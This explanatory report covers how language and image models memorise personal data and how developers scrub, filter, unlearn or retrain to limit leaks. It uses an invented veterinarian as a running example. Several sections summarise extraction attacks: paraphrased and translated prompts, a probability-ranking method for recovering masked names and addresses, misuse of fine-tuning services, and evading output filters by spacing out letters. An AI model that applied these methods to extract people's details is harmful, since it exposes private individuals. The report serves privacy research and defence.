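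The exact wording of a prompt may matter more than its length. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) used a language model to paraphrase web passages from the Pile in English. The paraphrases produced only a quarter to a third as many correct email addresses and Twitter handles as the original wording. Close translations often did better than paraphrases. Multilingual models prompted in French, Italian, Spanish or German still completed up to 69 per cent as many email addresses as they did in English. A developer that tests for leaks in only one language will miss some prompts that extract personal data.

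### Newer and commercial models

Pythia and GPT-J are old, small by current standards, and open. Researchers use them because their training data are public. Nazare and colleagues ran the same test on two newer open families, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with prompts of 200 tokens. In English, the correct completions work out at these rates:

| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Twitter handles |
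|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 15.5% | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 7.0% | 12.9% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 7.0% | 9.5% | 6.6% |

The newer models completed these details less often, but they still completed hundreds of them. Their developers have not said whether they trained on these passages, so the rates could be lower only because the training data included fewer of them. The team also didn't exclude prompts that hinted at the answer. Phone numbers were not especially hard to extract here, unlike in the Pythia test, perhaps because the prompts were longer or the passages contained similar numbers nearby.

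Commercial models are harder to test because outsiders don't know what is in their corpora. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, addressed this by testing with well-known books. They extracted long, nearly word-for-word passages from four models released in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. For Gemini and Grok, they did not need to bypass any safeguards. This shows that a model can retain long texts after its developer trains it for public use, and that the safeguards of the time did not reliably prevent their extraction. But famous books appear online in many copies and quotations, so they are closer to an address that occurs hundreds of times than to one local news story, and the study gives no rate for personal data.

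Developers have long known that their models might reveal such data. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that its training data might include publicly available personal information. It listed precautions, including removing this information where feasible and training the model to refuse requests for it.

The percentages from older models can't be applied directly to today's commercial ones. Current models are generally much larger, which favours memorisation, but their corpora are larger too, which dilutes each detail. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 30 times as many as in the largest experiment by Wei and colleagues. Refusals and output filters, which a later section covers, also reduce what users see. The effect of repetition is most likely to carry over, since it appears in both the Enron tests and the controlled experiment. People whose details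 appear on many pages are probably still at much greater risk than people whose details appear once.

### Faces from names

Image models can generate a face from a name. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues tested this in *NAMESAKES* (2026) on 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, from celebrities to obscure figures. They asked four models from the Stable Diffusion XL and Flux families for four images of each person, and used face-recognition software to compare the results with a real photograph. The models tended to produce better likenesses of more famous people. When the models had not memorised a name, they made up a plausible face, apparently using what the name suggested about the person's background.

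The team also developed a way to tell the two apart without a photograph. They invented a similar name for each person, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Images of a memorised person tend to show the same face each time, while images for an unfamiliar name vary more and look more like those for other unfamiliar names. On the model where the method worked best, it separated real names from fictitious ones with 79 per cent accuracy, and 90 per cent for the more famous half. For the least famous tenth, it did little better than chance on any model.

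Nerida is less prominent than almost anyone in that group, so these models would probably invent a face for her. That would protect her real appearance, although people might believe the invented face is hers. The sample included only public figures, so the test doesn't rule out that the models could produce a likeness of a private person whose photographs appear on many websites.

Researchers can also extract whole training pictures. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how Carlini and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion by entering the captions of heavily duplicated images. In another experiment, they recovered 1,280 pictures from models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. This required a searchable copy of the training set and several models trained on different parts of it. Generating a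 recognisable likeness of a celebrity takes much less effort, since the user needs only the name.

### Asking without access to the corpus

Someone who wants Nerida's income from the census has to get into the ABS's files, or into the DataLab, where the rows have no names and staff check every result. A person with a copy of GPT-J can collect Enron addresses without opening the Enron emails. They don't need to know who worked at the company, and nobody reviews the replies. They would need the emails to confirm which addresses are real, but a spammer can just write to all of them. Even if the emails were locked away under the ABS's rules, GPT-J would still produce the same addresses from the same blank headers.

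## Finding and replacing names in running text

The ABS can move names to a separate store because the census form has a box for them. A web page has no such box, so to keep Nerida Quilty's name out of a model, developers have to find it among the other words on the page and then decide what to put in its place, a process they call scrubbing.

### Pattern rules and trained recognisers

A pattern rule describes an identifier character by character. A simple rule for email addresses matches a run of letters, digits or dots, then an @ sign, then another run with a dot in it. On the website of Nerida's clinic, it finds "quilty@carrowvet.example" but misses "quilty at carrowvet dot example". Pattern rules need very little computing, so developers can run them over trillions of words. But they only work for identifiers with a fixed format, which names don't have. A rule that matched any two capitalised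 words would find "Carrow Creek" as well as "Nerida Quilty".

A trained recogniser is a model that labels words by their context. People mark the names, places and dates in a set of example texts, and the recogniser learns to predict those marks. In "Carrow Creek's only vet, Nerida Quilty, turned 55 on Saturday", it should label "Nerida" as the start of a person's name and "Quilty" as the end, even if neither word was in its examples, because the surrounding words describe a person. Most of the studies below used Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines a recogniser with pattern rules.

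Recognisers find more kinds of identifier than patterns do, but take much longer. Subramani and colleagues considered Presidio slightly more accurate than patterns but "infeasibly slow" for a training corpus. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's recogniser privacy-filter needed about a second for every 512 tokens on an ordinary processor. At that speed, one processor would take about 24 years to scan the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, and about 930 years to scan 15 trillion.

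Running a recogniser may cost too much for a university, but the cost is small next to that of training a large model. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. Privacy-filter uses 50 million parameters for each token, so it needs about 100 million operations to read one. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 420 billion operations per token, or 4,200 times as many, so cost is a weak reason for the developer of such a model to do without a recogniser.

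### Counting the errors

A detector can flag something that isn't an identifier, which lowers its precision, or miss something that is, which lowers its recall. Suppose a page contains ten names, and a detector flags twelve phrases, nine of which are names. Its precision is 9/12, or 0.75, and its recall is 9/10, or 0.9. The missed name stays in the corpus, and replacing the three wrongly flagged phrases damages the text without protecting anyone's privacy.

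Subramani and colleagues wrote new pattern rules for three kinds of identifier, ran them over the Pile, and checked samples of the matches by hand to estimate how many were real.

| Identifier | Detections | Expected to be real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US and Canadian phone numbers | 1.28 million | 278,000 | 22% |
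| The same with the +1 country code | 172,000 | 29,000 | 17% |

Phone numbers are hard to identify because many other things are ten digits long. The team's rules reject impossible area codes, obvious dummies such as 123-456-7890, and numbers that appear near words like "ISBN". Average precision was still only about 0.3, and the estimated totals imply a little less. One false alarm was 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, which begins with the area code for Dallas. Older patterns from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which counted identifiers in ten corpora, had almost zero precision for phone numbers in the same audit. The new rules follow the North American numbering plan, so they would not recognise Nerida's Australian number.

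The audit measured only precision. To measure recall, people would have to search whole documents for identifiers that the patterns missed. The 12.6 million is therefore an estimate of the real addresses that the patterns found, and the Pile contains an unknown number of others.

Researchers have measured recall for names on smaller collections where they already knew which words were names. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) reports a test in which Presidio found 99 per cent of the names, with a precision of 0.69. In a corpus with a billion mentions of people's names, a detector with the same recall would find 990 million and miss 10 million. At the same precision, it would make about 1.43 billion detections in all, and so would also remove some 445 million words or phrases that were not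 names.

Suppose Nerida's name appears in the footer of 200 pages on her clinic's website. On average, two mentions would survive. If the detector's mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. In practice, a detector that misses the name in one footer will probably miss it in the others, so it would remove either nearly all the copies or almost none. Cutting 200 copies to two would still help a great deal, since models mostly memorise details that occur many times.

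Recall can also be much lower than 99 per cent. Sadani and Kumar tested privacy-filter on 100 invented forms, such as payslips and bank statements, and measured a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.63. Dates caused the most false alarms, and non-English addresses caused the most misses. As with linkage codes, the errors affect some groups more than others.

### What corpus builders remove

Most companies say little about how they prepare their training data, but several open projects have published their methods. *Dolma* (2024) describes an English corpus of 3 trillion tokens, and *GlotCC* (2024) describes a collection of web pages in minority languages. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of Swiss models trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. *The German Commons* (2025) presents 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text.

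| Project | Identifiers it looks for | What it does with them |
|---|---|---|
| *Dolma* | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | Replaces up to five on a page with placeholders; deletes pages with six or more |
| *GlotCC* | Email addresses, public IP addresses | Puts in dummy values |
| *Apertus* | Email addresses, IP addresses, international bank account numbers | Puts in placeholders |
| *The German Commons* | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, credit card and bank account numbers, web addresses | Puts in generic values |

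None of these lists includes people's names. The line on Nerida's clinic page would become something like "To reach Carrow Creek's vet, Nerida Quilty, write to email@example.com", and the news story about her hip would go into all four collections unchanged. The German corpus was processed with Presidio, which can recognise names, so speed cannot have been the only reason for leaving names in.

False alarms explain some of the other gaps. GlotCC left phone numbers in place because the patterns for detecting them were wrong so often. Apertus did not scrub mathematics or program code for the same reason, although programmers often put their email addresses at the top of their files.

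Dolma's rule of deleting pages with six or more identifiers targets staff directories and similar lists, which its builders reasoned would probably contain other personal details that the patterns can't detect. The rule is a sensible way to make up for weak detection, but it affected only 0.001 per cent of the web pages. The builders replaced identifiers on another 0.02 per cent.

The Apertus team removed far more text by excluding websites whose owners had opted out. Owners can publish a file that lists which crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, they refuse. The team checked these files in January 2025 and removed material from sites that by then refused AI crawlers, including pages copied as early as 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the non-English tokens, along with every name on those pages, including any that a detector would have missed.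 But only whoever runs a website can make this choice, so Nerida could block crawlers from her clinic's pages but not from the local news site.

### Names and faces in image collections

Image collections contain names in their captions and often in the pictures too, where text-search tools miss them. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion images with captions. They examined a random 0.1 per cent of it and used software to read any writing in the pictures. Presidio flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the writing of 3.3 million images. Many of these were false alarms, so the team manually checked the examples it counted.

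The researchers found photographs of credit cards, passports and driver's licences. They also confirmed that 168 résumés belonged to real people by matching each to an online profile or news article, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés in the full collection. Some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Scrubbing the captions with a pattern rule would not have removed any of this.

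CommonPool's creators tried to protect people by blurring faces. They chose a free face detector with a recall of about 91 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for a commercial one. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed faces in at least 100 million images. Of 139 pictures of people whose captions gave their full name and their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, 20 had no blurring. Anyone who downloads the collection can also switch the blurring off. The files list the position of every detected face so that the download program can blur it, and the same list helps anyone who wants to collect the faces.

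### Four ways to replace a name

After a detector finds a name, the developer has to decide what to do with it. Suppose the news story says, "Nerida Quilty was back at the showgrounds on Monday, five weeks after her hip operation", and a court notice elsewhere in the corpus says she owes a feed merchant A$38,000.

| Replacement | News story | Court notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "was back at the showgrounds on Monday, five weeks after her hip operation" | "owes a feed merchant A$38,000" |
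| Placeholder | "[NAME] was back at the showgrounds on Monday, five weeks after her hip operation" | "[NAME] owes a feed merchant A$38,000" |
| Random surrogate | "Helen Marsh was back at the showgrounds on Monday, five weeks after her hip operation" | "Joan Petrie owes a feed merchant A$38,000" |
| Same code everywhere | "P5093 was back at the showgrounds on Monday, five weeks after her hip operation" | "P5093 owes a feed merchant A$38,000" |

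Deleting names leaves broken sentences for the model to learn from. A placeholder keeps the grammar but doesn't distinguish between people, so a report of a lawsuit may read "[NAME] sued [NAME]". Surrogates, or realistic substitute names, keep the text natural, but if the software picks a new one at every mention, one person in a story will appear to be several.

Of the four methods, using the same code everywhere preserves the most information and is the closest to a census linkage code. Both join records about one person. Anyone who reads the two sentences in the last row learns that the person who had the hip operation is in debt. Every further page adds to the profile, and a reader who recognises Nerida on any page can attach her name to the rest. For this reason, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) treat consistent codes as a weaker form of scrubbing in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally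 Identifiable Information in Language Models*. They replaced every identifier with the same mask, without marking whether it was a name or a place.

The ABS manages this risk by removing the codes before analysts receive the data. An AI developer can't do the same, because the code is part of the sentence that the model trains on. The model might learn that P5093 had a hip operation and owes money, just as it learns facts about named people. A plain hash of the name, used as a code, is also vulnerable to a dictionary attack.

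A compromise is to keep one surrogate for each person within a document and choose a new one for the next document. The news story would then still make sense, without any connection to the court notice. Sadani and Kumar set out to keep surrogates consistent within each document, but to save computing time their software stored the surrogate for each name and reused it across the whole collection, so each surrogate was in effect a realistic-looking code for a name. Developers could avoid this by clearing the stored surrogates after every document, though this would take more computing.

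The choice of replacement doesn't affect how many names the detector misses. In the tests by Sadani and Kumar, 24.9 per cent of the real identifiers were still in the text, whether the software used placeholders, random surrogates or surrogates written by a small language model. But surrogates make the missed names harder to spot, because a reader can't easily tell them from the invented ones. In a text full of placeholders, any name still showing is obviously real.

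However, an invented name may belong to somebody. There are real people called Helen Marsh, and a model might learn that one of them had a hip operation. For other identifiers, developers can choose values unlikely to lead to anyone. GlotCC replaced IP addresses with six that did not respond when tested. There is no similar stock of unused human names that look natural.

Placeholders also make the text much less useful for some purposes. Sadani and Kumar trained new name recognisers on 400 English documents and tested them on original text. They scored each recogniser by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The recogniser trained on original text scored 0.96, the one trained on random surrogates scored 0.66, and the one trained on placeholders scored 0, because its training text contained no names.

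The language model was meant to write better surrogates than a program that picks from lists. At first, it copied from the examples in its instructions and offered "Alice Johnson" as a substitute for a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name. Changing the examples to suit each language mostly fixed this. The text then read more naturally than text with random surrogates, but recognisers trained on it scored lower (0.35 against 0.51 in a smaller test) because the model used a narrow range of names.

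### Namesakes and public figures

A code based only on the name is the same for every John Smith in the corpus, so the resulting profile combines one man's conviction, another's bankruptcy and a third's football career. The ABS can usually separate people with the same name by birth date, sex and address, but a web page may give none of these, or give them only in phrases such as "turned 55 on Saturday". One person can just as easily get several codes. "Nerida Quilty", "Dr Quilty" and "Ms N. Quilty" may get three unless the software links them to the same person.

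Removing all names would also remove much of the information people want from a model, such as who wrote a novel or who won an election. Hong and colleagues examined 12.8 million CommonPool samples and found mentions of 45,829 different living celebrities, drawn from a list of people with Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. A developer could keep the names on such a list and scrub the others.

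Namesakes would cause trouble here too. Lukas and colleagues gave the invented example of a sentence about an Ohio resident called Jim Carrey who was convicted of embezzlement. A list of exceptions that protected the actor's name from scrubbing would also leave this man's name in the corpus, along with his conviction. To tell them apart, software would have to compare each mention with information about the famous person, which takes more work than recognising a name and adds another source of mistakes. For a similar reason, the CommonPool audit had to leave out celebrities such as the rapper 50 Cent, whose name also appears in text that has nothing to do with him.

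A person's fame also doesn't make every fact about them public. Another example from Lukas and colleagues is a sentence that gives Barack Obama an invented medical diagnosis. If the diagnosis were real, the sentence might be a serious breach of privacy, and a rule that keeps the names of former presidents would let it through. Scrubbing works on names, but privacy here depends on the connection between a name and a fact. This may be one reason corpus builders have limited scrubbing to email addresses and numbers, which they can remove without depriving a model of much information about the world.

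### What masking prevents, and what it doesn't

Lukas and colleagues measured how much scrubbing reduces leaks from a trained model. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and fine-tuned it, which means that they trained the finished model further on a smaller collection. One of their collections consisted of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. These are the results for a large version of GPT-2 on the judgments:

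| Test | Original text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details recovered by generating text freely | 23% | 0% |
| Masked details filled in correctly | 18% | 0% |
| The same, choosing from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |

The zeros are unreliable because the researchers used the same recognisers to scrub the text and to count the leaks. An unusual name that the recognisers missed stayed in the training text, and they would probably miss it again when the model produced it. Lukas and colleagues acknowledged this problem and cited another test in which recognisers found between 77 and 93 per cent of identifiers. Scrubbing probably reduced leakage to well below that of the original model, but not to zero.

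Scrubbing was also much less effective at hiding whether a particular sentence had been in the training data. The team scored an attack by how often it ranked a training sentence above a new one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scrubbing lowered the score only from 0.96 to 0.82. Just being included can be sensitive, as with the list of cancer patients that an ABS linker might see.

The model also became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words at each step, rose from 9 to 16. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because a model can't predict names that weren't in its training data. The original model scored 14 when the identifiers it generated were masked too.

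All of this assumes that the developer masks the text before training. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, examined what happens when a developer trains on the original text and lets others see only a masked copy. An attacker who has the masked copy and query access to the model prompts it many times to reproduce the passage with the gaps filled, and collects the names, places and dates it generates. The attacker then ranks these by the probability the model assigns to each in the passage, adjusted for the probability the same model assigned before fine-tuning. A detail that became much more likely during fine-tuning probably came from the private text.

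The researchers tried this on four open models and three collections. The top-ranked answer was right for between 11 and 33 per cent of the masked items, about twice the rate of earlier methods. Places were easier to recover than people's names because there are fewer places, and some correct answers were probably guesses at large cities. Longer passages usually helped. On the court judgments, one model's success rate rose from 23 per cent for passages of 50 to 100 words to 35 per cent for passages of 150 to 200 words.

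Meng and colleagues tested models that had trained on unscrubbed data. Their experiment shows that masking a copy for publication doesn't protect people if the developer also releases a model that learned from the original. The masked copy even helps the attacker by supplying the context of each missing detail. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that scrubbed training data is not safe. They didn't test models with any defences.

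### Private details in medical and legal chatbots

Furukawa and Oprea studied a case closer to what a hospital or law firm might do if it fine-tuned a chatbot on its own conversations. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, with the replies, and invented names, birth dates, email addresses and home towns for the people who had asked them. A language model then extended each conversation with requests that need these details, such as finding a nearby hospital or writing to a doctor. Each invented person appeared in two or three conversations on average. Because the details were fictitious, researchers could compare the model before and after fine-tuning to see how much it had learned from these conversations and how much it could guess.

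The attacker in this study knows a person's name, and sometimes more, and wants their email address, city or birth date. The attacker can send prompts to the model and see the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Ordinary search methods drop an answer as soon as its opening looks unlikely, so the researchers designed one that keeps many partial answers until they are complete. For cities and birth dates, it then ranks each candidate C by this score:

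```
score(C) = log P(C | prompt about the person) − log P(C | prompt about nobody in particular)
```

Suppose the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.10 after either prompt. Sydney's score is 0, because the person's name made no difference. If Dubbo has a probability of 0.02 after the prompt about Nerida and 0.001 after the general one, Dubbo's score is log 20, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. Dubbo therefore ranks above Sydney, although the model gives Sydney a higher probability.

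The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the right answer was among the 50 highest-ranked candidates. These are their results on the medical conversations for Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| What the attacker knew | Detail | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| Name only | City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Name and masked conversation | Email address | 9.0% | 20.8% |
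| Name and masked conversation | City | 8.0% | 22.6% |

The success rate for birth dates never exceeded about 3 per cent. The city figures exclude New York and Los Angeles, which the model suggested for almost everyone. As in the experiment by Meng and colleagues, having a masked copy of the text helped the attacker.

Fifty guesses is a lot to allow an attacker. With five, an attacker who knew only the name found 4.6 per cent of the email addresses, up from 2.5 per cent before fine-tuning. A spammer could easily write to 50 addresses, but a list of 50 cities is little help in finding where someone lives. For most people in the data, the attack would produce nothing reliable. But the risk grew with the size of the model. When the attacker had a short summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the five-guess success rate for email addresses by 4.8 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter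 model and by 13.8 points in the 14-billion-parameter model. The attack also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose parameters are not public. Fine-tuning raised its 50-guess rate for email addresses from 5.5 to 13.2 per cent.

The researchers made sure that the private details appeared in the assistant's replies, for example in a finished letter, because this type of fine-tuning applies the training penalty only to those replies. This made memorisation more likely. A chatbot trained on conversations in which only the patients mentioned such details would probably reveal less.

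The researchers then masked the conversations with Presidio and compared its output with the details they had inserted.

| Type of detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Phone numbers | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Locations | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Dates | 0.13 | 1.00 |

Presidio missed nearly half of the location mentions or masked them under the wrong label, such as a street address marked as a person. It left 38 per cent of locations readable, but only 1 per cent of phone numbers. It caught every birth date, but seven out of eight things it masked as dates were something else, including quantities of medication. A medical model trained on this text would therefore lose some of the information most important to its work.

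Masking did little harm by the usual measures. Perplexity on the medical data rose only from 2.37 to 2.47. It did more harm when users asked for something that required personal details. The model trained on the original text never left a placeholder in these answers, but after masking, only 64.3 per cent of the medical answers and 84.8 per cent of the legal ones were free of placeholders. A patient who asked for a letter with her birth date in it might get a placeholder instead of the date, even though she had just typed it, because the model had learned to write letters this way from thousands of masked replies. The rate of good answers may be lower still, because the measure doesn't check whether the details in a placeholder-free answer are correct.

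Furukawa and Oprea did not repeat their attack on the masked models, so the study doesn't show how much protection masking provided in return for this loss of usefulness. They also tested only placeholders. Surrogates would give the model complete letters to learn from and might avoid most of the unusable answers, but they would not help with the missed locations.

### Keeping identifiers out of the penalty

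Another approach leaves the identifiers in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal, 2025) describes a version for models that learn by filling in blanks. Normally, the training program blanks out random words and penalises the model for wrong guesses. In this version, the program never blanks out a word that could identify someone, so the model can use "Quilty" as a clue to other words but isn't trained to produce it.

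Boutet and colleagues use a recogniser to list names and other direct identifiers. To catch indirect ones, they add any word that occurs in only one patient's files, such as "vertebra" if only one patient's notes mention it. This deals with a weakness of ordinary scrubbing, which removes names but leaves rare facts for the model to memorise. In tests on hospital records and legal texts, they found that the method gave a good balance between privacy and usefulness.

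The method depends on knowing whose file each word came from. Hospitals have that information, but a web corpus has no record of which pages are about Nerida. Checking single words is also too crude, because "only" and "vet" are common, while the phrase "Carrow Creek's only vet" identifies her. Developers could list rare phrases as well, but most phrases of four or five words are rare in any collection, so the list would soon cover much of the text.

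The Apertus team used a simpler method that needs no list. To make it harder for a model to learn long passages word for word, the team left 2 per cent of tokens out of the training loss, and it reported no drop in performance. But the method selects tokens regardless of their meaning, so the model still trains on "Quilty" about 49 times out of 50.

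## Restricting access and deleting data after a model is trained

Scrubbing leaves many names in the training text. The two remaining steps of the census scheme are to restrict access and to destroy the names by a set date. A developer can apply both to its corpus, but the trained model needs separate treatment.

### Who can reach what

| Who | What they can reach | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
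| Corpus staff | The text, with names and facts in the same sentences | Logins, activity logs, access to only part of the corpus |
| Customers who fine-tune the model | Its replies, and its behaviour, which their own data changes | Checks on the files they upload |
| Users of a hosted model | Its replies, and sometimes the probabilities of tokens | Refusals, filters, caps on the number of queries |
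| Holders of downloaded parameters | Everything the model retains | A licence |

Restrictions on corpus staff work much as they do at the ABS, but they protect only the corpus.

Customers who fine-tune a model can do more to extract personal data from it than ordinary users can. Furukawa and Oprea describe an earlier attack in which the attacker uses a developer's fine-tuning service to train the model on a few real names paired with personal details. This makes the model more likely to output other people's details from its original training data.

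A customer might also expose someone by accident. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text containing real Enron email addresses, each of which appeared only once. They tested the models after every tenth of the training and found 177 addresses that a model had not revealed at first but did reveal after training on similar ones. When they removed the later text that shared a name with these addresses and repeated that stage of training, all but 10 stopped appearing. A company that fine-tuned a model on its staff list might therefore cause it to reveal the address of a stranger who shares an employee's name. The team tested this only within a single round of fine-tuning, so it is less certain that fine-tuning would also reveal addresses from a model's original training.

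Furukawa and Oprea's attack needs token probabilities to rank its guesses. The developer of a hosted model can make such attacks harder by returning only text, though a user can still estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times.

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can read every probability it assigns and fine-tune it without oversight. The DRCF, a group of UK regulators, suggests in *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* that developers of closed models may be able to rely on technical controls, such as an interface that lets them monitor use. Developers who rely on licences must show that the terms work in practice, which is hard when the model is a file on a stranger's computer. As with the Medicare records, the publisher can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

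### What filters and refusals can stop

Output filters and refusals restrict access to what a model has memorised without removing it. An output filter is a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it. It might look for text in the format of an email address, or for names on a list. A refusal comes from the model itself, which the developer has trained to decline certain requests.

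In a consultation by the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), generative AI developers and industry bodies mainly argued that retraining a model to erase someone's data was impractical or technically infeasible. They proposed handling erasure in the application, particularly with output filters.

Filters do have advantages. A developer can add Nerida's email address to a blocklist in minutes, and the block applies to every user of the hosted model at once. A filter also blocks the address whether the model memorised it or guessed it correctly.

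However, an output filter has the same gaps as the pattern rules used for scrubbing, and a user can exploit them by asking for the address with a space between the letters. The hip operation has no fixed format for a filter to match. Blocking the name "Nerida Quilty" would catch some replies about the operation but miss any that called her "Carrow Creek's only vet". It would also hide her from farmers looking for a vet, and hide anyone else with her name. The blocklist would be sensitive too, since it would name people who wanted something kept private.

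Some methods that researchers call unlearning only restrict access to information. They change the prompt before the model processes it, or adjust the probabilities before the software picks a token. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods leave the parameters unchanged, so anyone who has the parameters can skip the extra step and recover the information immediately.

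Checking a table before it leaves the DataLab is much easier than filtering a chatbot's replies. The ABS officer knows who made the table and for which project, and can apply a simple rule that no row about an individual may leave. A chatbot can't follow that rule, because people use it to ask about individuals, such as authors and politicians. A filter usually can't tell whether a statement is true, whether the person is private, or where the model learned the information. Having people check the replies would also cost too much. If a service produced 10 million replies a day and each took a minute to check, it would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

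### A model kept inside one hospital

Restricting access works well when everyone who can query a model may already read the records it was trained on. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its discharge summaries, runs it on its own computers without sharing the parameters outside the hospital, and opens it only to doctors who can look up any of those patients. A doctor who extracts a patient's diagnosis from the model could have found it in the records system. The hospital can also log each query, as the ABS does in the DataLab, and cancel the login of anyone who misuses the model.

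This protection depends on everyone who uses the model being allowed to see the data it was trained on. A hospital's records system can show a billing clerk the invoices and hide the psychiatric notes, but a single model trained on both can't reliably withhold the notes from the clerk. The hospital could deny the clerk access to the model, or train a separate model on the invoices alone. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) mentions another design, which routes each query either to a part of the model trained on private details or to a sanitised part.

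The hospital loses most of this protection if it sends the model to another medical centre. In *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, Boutet and Magnana (2025) begin by imagining a hospital that has already paid to train a model on its raw records and wants to remove the patients' details before sharing it.

### Why deleting the page isn't enough

Each small change that training makes to the parameters follows this formula:

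```
new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient
```

where the gradient gives the direction in which the penalty on the current batch of text rises fastest. When the batch includes the story about Nerida, the step moves the parameters towards predicting her name, and all later steps start from there. Deleting the story afterwards can't undo a calculation that has already happened.

Boutet and Magnana describe an earlier method that would subtract the training step that included her story. The developer records which examples were in each batch and how the parameters changed, then undoes the relevant changes. But some of the story's influence would remain, because all the later gradients depended on parameters it had already changed. The subtraction would also undo changes that came from other people's text in the same batch. The records take up a lot of space. At two bytes per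 parameter, a single saved step for a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes.

### Retraining without the data

The most reliable method is to delete the story and train a new model from scratch, so that its parameters never depend on the story. Hu and colleagues tested this on a small scale by fine-tuning a model on invented personal details, leaving out those of some people. Their method for recovering hidden information then did about as well as guessing.

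Retraining a large model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A thousand chips that each manage 400 trillion operations a second would need about six months. No developer would do that for one request, but a developer could collect requests and apply them all when it next trains a model. Nerida's details would then stay in the current model until the developer withdrew it.

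The developer would also have to find every copy of her details, including the address in her clinic's page footers.

### How removing one person can expose another

Borkar and colleagues found that even full retraining without some people's data can expose other people's. They gave a fine-tuned model 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and collected every training email address in its output. They deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again, and repeated the prompts. The new model produced none of the deleted addresses, but it revealed others that the first had not. The team deleted these too and repeated the process. After four rounds, the prompts produced no more addresses.

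Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check that this was not chance variation between training runs, the team trained five more models without deleting anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses.

For example, suppose a prompt leads the model to the start of an address, "nerida.", and it gives "quilty" a probability of 0.40, "quinn" 0.35, and everything else 0.25. With greedy decoding, the reply contains Nerida Quilty's address. She asks for her data to be deleted, and in the retrained model "quilty" falls to 0.02. If the other options keep their proportions, "quinn" rises to about 0.57. The same prompt now gives Nerida Quinn's address, although nobody added anything about her.

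The measurements fit this account. The original model already assigned higher probabilities to the newly exposed addresses than to addresses that no model ever revealed, so it had been close to generating the newly exposed ones from the start.

Greedy decoding probably exaggerates the harm. An attacker who sampled randomly from the first model would have got "quinn" about a third of the time before the deletion. In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues used random sampling and found that adding people's addresses made the existing ones easier to extract in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one group of addresses, the number extracted rose more than sevenfold. Large-scale deletion may therefore lower the average risk for the people who remain while raising it for a few of them. A developer that retrains after deletion requests should test again for everyone's details, not only those it removed.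 The ABS doesn't have this problem, because destroying one name doesn't make another easier to read.

### Making partial retraining cheaper

A developer can plan for deletion by dividing the corpus into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. If Nerida's story is in one part, the developer only has to retrain the model for that part, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all 20. Saving copies during training reduces the computation further, because the developer can restart from the last copy made before her story was used.

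Retraining only the affected parts saves less computing as deletion requests accumulate. If 50 stories to be deleted were spread at random over 20 parts, about 92 per cent of the parts would contain at least one. Boutet and Magnana warn that these methods can still need a lot of computing when there is much to forget. Pages about one person could also fall into many parts unless the developer sorted them by website first. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the text, a serious drawback when the aim is a broadly capable model.

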